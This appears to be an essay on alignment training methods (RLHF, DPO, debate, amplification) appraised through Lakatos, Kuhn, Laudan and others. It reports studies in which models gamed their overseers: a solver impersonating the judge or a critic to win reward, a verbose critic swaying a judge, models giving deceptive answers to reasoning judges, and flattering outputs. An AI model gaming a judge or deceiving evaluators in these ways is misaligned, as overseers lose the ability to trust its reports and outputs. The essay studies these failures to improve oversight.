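Debate and iterated amplification, both from 2018, are meant for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of a model, and combines the answers. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. The original experiments used small algorithmic problems, and amplification seems to have had far fewer tests since than debate.

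In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Early tests had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges often did no better than when they answered alone.

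Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, arranged so that about half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, their stand-in for RLHF, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The contrast favours debate, but people who had read a debate were still wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

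*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. On code and logic problems, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Three of the five pairs of models met this condition. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

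These experiments all tested whether debate helps a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems, a second copy criticized each solution, and a weaker, frozen model judged whether the answer was right. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in training.

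In the baseline, with no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

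The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote long critiques that the judge found persuasive, and it won almost every time. The limit fixed this, but it is a workaround and may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Debate has produced one result beyond what it was designed to do. Kenton and colleagues expected an extra round, in which the solver answers the critic, to help more when the judge was weaker. The extra round had given no advantage with the standard judge, but it did help a weakened one. This confirmed their prediction, though the result is modest and limited to maths.

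They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The model exploited these comparisons even faster than it did grades for single solutions, because factors other than correctness influenced the judge's choices. This counts against the narrow core, at least where answers are simply right or wrong.

Debate is only partly a rival, however. It gives the judge more information, but developers still turn the verdict into a score and train the model to raise it, so debate fits the broad core. In the original version the judge chooses between two sides, so a defender of the narrow core could adopt debate as a better way to collect comparisons. If debate eventually works on questions without checkable answers, preference optimization may absorb it.

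### RLHF comes last

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, shows how developers can combine RLHF with other kinds of reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general agent tasks, coding agents and web search, in that order. RLHF came last, because the team thought its reward was the easiest to game and wanted to expose the model to it only briefly. Instruction following came early even though it used a rubric judge rather than a program, because the model could already do most of what the rubrics required, so cheating could add little to its reward.

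RLHF raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Other scores that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Earlier stages had made answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none had explicitly checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content. RLHF therefore made improvements that the other methods had not, some of which corrected problems those methods had caused.

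The gains may look larger than they are, because a language model scores the answers on Arena-Hard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to give deceptive answers that also scored well on this benchmark. There is no evidence that Rufus-Air did the same, but human comparisons would be more convincing.

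*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a similar division, in which RLHF dominates alignment and checkable rewards improve step-by-step reasoning. This division may last because the methods suit different tasks, or it may be a stage in RLHF's replacement.

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos discussed new programmes that begin as grafts on older ones. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, for example, relied on a theory of electromagnetism that it contradicted. The two programmes coexist at first, but as the new one grows stronger, its supporters try to replace the older one entirely. Checkable rewards also grew out of an older programme, RLHF, though they don't contradict it. DeepSeek's GRPO is a simplified version of the PPO algorithm used for InstructGPT, and R1-Zero kept a small KL penalty,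 although DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The two approaches have since begun to compete, with rubrics now being used for open-ended tasks and DeepSeek-V4 doing without a conventional reward model.

Judged by the narrow core, this looks more like a retreat than a healthy specialization. In 2022 InstructGPT's developers applied RLHF to almost any written request. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and Amazon also kept its RLHF short. Both limited it because they were worried about reward hacking, a known weakness of the method, rather than because they had discovered where it works best. But no rival has clearly replaced preference optimization where it is still used, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that rubrics aren't ready to. A useful experiment would repeat Rufus-Air's last stage with a rubric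 judge in place of the reward model and have people compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which.

If its core is defined broadly, the preference optimization programme has not retreated. Checkable rewards, rubrics and debate all fit that definition and have extended the programme to harder tasks. The critique of preferences is mainly a disagreement about what the evaluations should measure.

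### Does RLHF distract from the real problem?

Some critics think this contest between approaches is about the wrong problem. They see the hard problem as supervising systems whose work people can't evaluate, and RLHF depends on people being able to evaluate it. RLHF also makes today's models pleasant and profitable, which draws talent and money to problems that don't matter much in the long run and may give developers false confidence. On this view, even a long series of successful predictions about chatbots would not be progress on the hard problem.

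The best reply is that work on the harder problem has drawn heavily on RLHF. Gao and colleagues' study of reward models showed how to measure the way training exploits an imperfect judge, and Kenton and colleagues used the same idea to show that debate helps. Researchers could not have run that experiment without a working method of training on judgements. This doesn't show that the field has divided its effort well, since it could have learned as much from fewer variants of DPO and started serious debate training sooner.

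Lakatos would have had some sympathy with the developers, because he thought that scientists in a strong programme may rationally put aside even technologically urgent anomalies in the hope that these will later turn into successes. But astronomers harmed nobody by putting Mercury's orbit aside for fifty years. If developers may soon deploy systems they can't supervise, they have a reason to work on supervision now, whether or not preference optimization is progressive.

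## Is it overreach to judge training methods this way?

Many engineers would find this appraisal overblown. RLHF had a known objective, DPO optimized roughly the same objective with less computing, and developers adopted it because it was cheaper and simpler. When a chemical plant switches to a cheaper catalyst, its engineers compare yield and cost. They don't ask whether the change led to novel predictions or call the old catalyst "degenerating".

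The history of DPO gives the sceptic further arguments. Its claimed equivalence to RLHF turned out to be partly false, which matters a great deal when appraising a theory, but the discovery did not make the models already trained with DPO any worse. Developers also show little loyalty to a hard core, as the Bathys team's choice of KTO over DPO suggests. And the label could do harm, since a funder who hears that research on a method is "degenerating" may conclude that the method doesn't work.

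The computer scientist Roger Needham made a similar case about AI in general. According to Partridge (1990), in *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, Needham compared AI with chemical engineering, found no real differences, and concluded that researchers should get on with the engineering and stop worrying about "foundations".

The objection runs together three claims, and a sceptic could be right about some and wrong about others:

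- Gains in efficiency aren't paradigm shifts.
- Lakatos's test doesn't apply to engineering.
- Developers need no appraisal of a method beyond its benchmark results.

### Was DPO a paradigm shift?

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) popularized the word "paradigm". Kuhn thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept, and only occasionally replace the framework. Wernick and Hall, in *Can Thomas Kuhn's Paradigms Help Us Understand Software Engineering?*, describe such a framework as a belief system that everyone working in the field must commit to.

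AI researchers borrowed this language early, sometimes with doubts. Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, wondered whether it was helpful to describe AI in "perhaps over-fashionable" Kuhnian terms, but did so anyway and diagnosed a crisis. Software engineers wanted programmers to specify a problem completely before solving it. Partridge and Wilks thought this was impossible for natural language, because people keep producing meaningful sentences that no specification covers. But they noted that no experimental result had contradicted anyone's theory, and took this as evidence that AI was engineering rather than science.

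Alignment researchers now often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Some complain that colleagues who use the word rarely say what they mean, and that most don't seem to have read Kuhn. The complaint seems fair, since the word could mean that researchers disagree about what counts as progress, or that nobody can yet test the main proposals on the systems they are meant for. More discussion might resolve the disagreement, but it wouldn't make those tests possible.

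DPO wasn't a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense, because a developer could switch from RLHF to DPO without changing any belief about what people's choices reveal or what makes an answer good.

Accounts written for technology lead to much the same conclusion. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti distinguished normal from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the start how a device works and how its parts are usually arranged, as most aircraft designers did by the late 1930s. Radical design, as with the first jet engines, begins without that knowledge. DPO falls between the two, because it kept RLHF's working principle but removed two parts that had seemed necessary. Most of the later variants are normal design, because they adjust a loss function whose purpose researchers already understood.

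The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea in a 1982 article, *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. He defined a technological paradigm as a standard pattern for solving chosen problems with particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers then move along a trajectory, improving the trade-offs that the pattern allows. Replacing vacuum tubes with semiconductors was a change of paradigm, and making transistors smaller and cheaper was movement along a trajectory. DPO improved the trade-off between cost and quality, so it belongs to RLHF's trajectory. Replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks answers is more plausibly a new paradigm, although it keeps much of RLHF's training procedure.

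Dosi's concept of a paradigm, though, would help explain why so many researchers rewrote DPO's loss function when the data and the tuning mattered more. He argued that a paradigm focuses engineers' attention so strongly that they become blind to alternatives.

The sceptic is therefore right that DPO was not a revolution, but Lakatos's test doesn't require one. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by calculating where an unseen planet must be. The discovery was one of the great successes of Newton's framework, though it left the framework unchanged. A training method can likewise add to what researchers know without changing any assumption in the hard core.

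### When does a cheaper method add to knowledge?

A cheaper training method can help researchers learn more if they spend the savings on better experiments. Suppose a DPO run costs a tenth as much as an RLHF run. The same budget then buys ten times as many runs, which shrinks the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect by a factor of about √10, or roughly three. In Li's comparison of the variants, five runs per method were too few to tell whether ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was real. With fifty runs each, a lead of about two points would have been statistically significant, so the larger experiment would have either confirmed ORPO's lead or shown that it was smaller than it first appeared.

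A method that needs little computing also lets more people take part. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that research requiring a lot of computing concentrates power in the companies that can afford it. Researchers elsewhere have to work on different problems, however good their ideas are. DPO lowered this barrier. Several of the experiments that exposed its faults, including that it can make the chosen answer less likely, needed only small models and fixed datasets.

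Dotan and Milli add a caution, using the example of golden rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who adopt it may come to depend on outside suppliers for things they wouldn't otherwise need. DPO creates a similar dependence, because a small group still needs a pretrained model that someone else paid for, and often uses comparisons labelled by another company's model.

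Experiments that need little compute also make misleading results easy to produce. Suppose that 19 variants perform no differently from DPO, and that researchers test each one at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. If 19 teams each test their own variant and only those that find an improvement by chance publish, readers will see a series of successes. DPO's low compute requirements therefore contributed to knowledge mainly where researchers used the compute they saved for repeated runs, equal tuning and tests that could count against their own ideas.

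### Does Lakatos's test apply to engineering?

Dotan and Milli examined how well Lakatos's ideas fit machine learning as a whole, looking at "model types" such as deep learning, decision trees and support vector machines. A researcher committed to deep learning behaves much like a member of a Lakatosian programme. When a network fails, the researcher adjusts its settings, or blames a shortage of data or computing power, and keeps using neural networks.

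But Dotan and Milli also found that a model type, unlike Newton's programme, doesn't consist of hypotheses, at least not in any straightforward way. Researchers may have hypotheses about which type will succeed, but they do much less theorizing than physicists. Dotan and Milli left open how useful the concept of a research programme is in such a field.

Lakatos's test is easier to apply to DPO than to a type of model such as a decision tree, which makes no claim about the world. DPO was presented with a claim that it is equivalent to RLHF, which other researchers could check. When the only reasoning given for a variant is that it scored higher, there is very little for Lakatos's test to assess, and the sceptic is right that it would be a strange way to judge the variant.

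In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) applied Lakatos's ideas to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, but they distinguished this research from engineering. Engineers want high benchmark scores, they wrote, while researchers in their own field want to find out how the brain works. By their distinction, research on why DPO does worse than methods that train on fresh answers counts as science, even when researchers publish it alongside a new product.

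A more serious problem with applying the test to engineering is that engineers learn a lot without predicting anything new. In one of Vincenti's case studies, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, changing the shape step by step and recording how each one performed. The results were mostly tables and charts, which aircraft designers needed because no theory of the time could reliably give them the same information. Lakatos would have given this work little credit, because it confirmed no surprising prediction.

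Mahadik and colleagues tried many combinations of β and learning rate in preference optimization. Their results gave developers information that no theory had supplied, as propeller tables did for engineers. A verdict of "degenerating" therefore means only that the field's explanations stopped leading to successful new predictions, even though researchers were still learning useful things.

The philosopher Larry Laudan offered a measure that gives engineers more of what they want. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he judged a line of research by the problems it solves, weighted by their importance, minus the difficulties it leaves or creates. A solved problem counts even if everyone knew about it beforehand. An unsolved problem counts against a theory mainly when a rival has solved it. Laudan was writing about science, so treating a high training bill as one of his problems stretches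 the account. With that allowance, DPO's record looks like this:

| Problem | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training is expensive and often unstable | Unsolved | Largely solved |
| Quality falls when training goes too far | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| A model learns less from old answers than from fresh ones | Avoided, because the model writes fresh answers | New, and the usual remedy gives up part of the saving |
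| The chosen answer can become less likely | Did not arise in this form | New, though filtering the data reduces it |

The verdict depends on how much weight each row gets. For a university group that can't afford reinforcement learning, the first row outweighs the rest, and DPO is clear progress. A company with plenty of computing power may care more about the third row and keep RLHF, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air. Laudan gave no agreed way to count or weigh problems, so a critic could make DPO look worse by splitting one fault into three.

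Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He thought it reasonable to work on a young approach that is solving problems quickly, even if an older one has solved more in total. DPO fit this description in late 2023, when it had few successes but was improving fast. For funders deciding where to put next year's money, the recent rate of progress is a better guide than Lakatos's labels, which are verdicts on the whole record.

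So the claim that Lakatos's test doesn't apply to engineering is half right. The test applies to the explanations engineers give for their methods, but it can't measure how useful the methods are. Laudan's approach is better for that.

### Are benchmarks enough?

A good test on a product's own tasks may well be enough for a developer who has to pick a training method for that one product this month. It isn't enough when developers need to know something the test didn't cover.

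In the chapter *Is there anything special about AI?* (1990), Needham listed three ways in which people had got computers to do harder things. The leading one had always been more computing power and memory, and the others were new algorithms and a better understanding of the problem. A higher benchmark score doesn't show which of these produced it. DeepSeek's engineers made that further judgement when they credited their improvements to data and practice environments rather than to a new algorithm.

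Choosing the benchmark is also a judgement. Dotan and Milli illustrate this with ImageNet, a competition in classifying photographs. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up, and researchers often give this as the reason for deep learning's rise. But one team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning in the previous 17 months, with much less effect on the field.

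Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was decisive in deep learning's rise. Its 2010 edition had about 1.5 million images in 1,000 classes, while the better-established PASCAL competition had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 classes. Deep learning does best with large amounts of data and computing, so researchers who came to treat ImageNet as the main test also favoured the conditions that suited deep learning. Someone who cared more about privacy, energy use or being able to explain a decision could reasonably have preferred a different test and a different winner.

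This doesn't show that researchers were wrong to switch. In 2020 Dotan and Milli pointed out that deep learning did less well at logical reasoning, but models like R1-Zero have since made that weakness look temporary. The hope that ImageNet inspired has largely proved right, but the 2012 result alone didn't justify it. Researchers who relied on that result were betting that success would carry over to other tasks.

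Tests of preference optimization have the same difficulty. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, so treating their results as decisive assumes that the model's preferences are a good stand-in for people's. In Li's maths experiment, even the choice of whether to accept a correct answer in the wrong format changed which method came first.

A psychological model called Centaur shows how far a good score can mislead. Its developers trained it to predict people's behaviour in experiments, and it did better than existing cognitive models in 159 cases out of 160. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues then tested it with changed materials. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur often repeated 256 correctly. It also responded within a millisecond in a reaction-time task when told to. Bowers describes these results in a comment on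 the philosopher Deborah Mayo's post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). He says the journal *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that the model wasn't a theory.

This reply is very close to the sceptic's view of DPO, and it is fair if Centaur is only a tool for predicting results like those it has seen. In that case, its failure to forget digits hardly matters. But its 159 wins are weak evidence that it works like a human mind, because a model that works quite differently could have won them too. Mayo's general rule is that results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the test had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

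Developers of assistants make both kinds of claim. A benchmark is enough to support "This model wins 60% of comparisons," but "This model is honest" covers situations nobody has tested. A high win rate can't support that claim if judges sometimes prefer flattery. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. If a theory implies which prompts will make sycophancy worse, as Shapira and colleagues' does, developers have a reason to test those prompts before release.

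Even researchers who are content to call AI engineering have wanted more than benchmark scores. Partridge and Wilks favoured building programs through a repeated cycle of running them, understanding the result, debugging and editing. They thought this would work only if researchers developed ways to guide the changes, since random ones were unlikely to succeed. They concluded that engineers also had to look for proper foundations. The claim that benchmarks are enough is therefore the weakest part of the sceptic's case.

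### How have earlier verdicts on AI held up?

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known use of Lakatos's vocabulary in AI, calling symbolic AI a clear example of a degenerating research programme. Symbolic AI was the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules that programmers wrote down. It began well, with programs that solved problems and one, SHRDLU, that followed English commands to move simulated blocks. But when researchers tried to make programs understand children's stories, they found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody managed to write that common sense down.

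Dreyfus was right to doubt that symbolic AI would lead to general intelligence. Language models now easily answer questions about children's stories, and they learned to do so by adjusting a network's connections rather than by following hand-written rules. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats the success of the neural network programme as obvious. But the title of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Can't Do*, was too broad, since neural networks run on computers too. Some researchers also still use symbolic methods, now in combination with neural networks.

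Lakatos's contribution to this success is less clear. Dreyfus had doubted symbolic AI since 1965, because he thought everyday understanding is mostly skill, which people can't turn into a list of facts. His forecast came from that argument, and he applied Lakatos's label only after neural networks had returned and researchers were already leaving symbolic AI for them. His summary of Lakatos also left out novel predictions. For Dreyfus, a programme degenerates when its techniques keep failing on important problems, which is closer to Laudan's measure. He was still using the label in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), and that year he said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over", according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

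The same history is a reason for caution in judging preference optimization. Frank Rosenblatt worked on neural networks in the late 1950s, and the approach then lay dormant for a long time. In 1975 an observer applying Lakatos's test could easily have condemned the programme that eventually won. There is also some doubt about which programme won. *The New Associationism* credits the recent successes to networks with many layers and a particular training method, rather than to neural networks in general. Here too, it matters whether the programme's core is defined narrowly or broadly.

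Doerig and colleagues reached the opposite kind of verdict, calling the use of neural networks to model the brain "highly progressive". Critics had pointed out that tiny changes to an image can fool a network but not a person, and some concluded that networks were useless as models of vision. Doerig and colleagues replied that such failures refute particular networks and show what to improve. They could also cite successful predictions. Researchers had used networks to design images that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than any natural image did. In another study, researchers used a network trained to classify objects as a guide to mapping part of the monkey's visual cortex, including areas whose purpose was unknown.

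These are better candidates for novel facts than most of what RLHF can offer. But Doerig and colleagues worked in the field they were praising, just as Dreyfus had spent decades criticizing the one he condemned. Some of the same researchers used the appraisal to answer critics. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues called it a defence "against an imaginary critique", since they had never said that one network's failure refuted them all. They had complained that researchers seldom ran controlled experiments that could have shown the networks to be unlike people, and calling the programme progressive did not answer that complaint.

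Later evidence has been mixed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted the neurons' activity better, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Above that, more accurate networks tended to predict it less well. A network from 2023 that beat people at the task matched the neurons no better than a small one from 2019.

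Doerig and colleagues had already noticed this trend in 2022 and concluded that their field needed its own models instead of borrowing engineers' best ones. Linsley and colleagues found some support for this. They trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important. The retrained networks matched recordings from monkeys' neurons significantly better, although the training had used no such recordings. Lakatos would have counted this in the programme's favour, because the improvement went beyond what the researchers had trained the networks to do.
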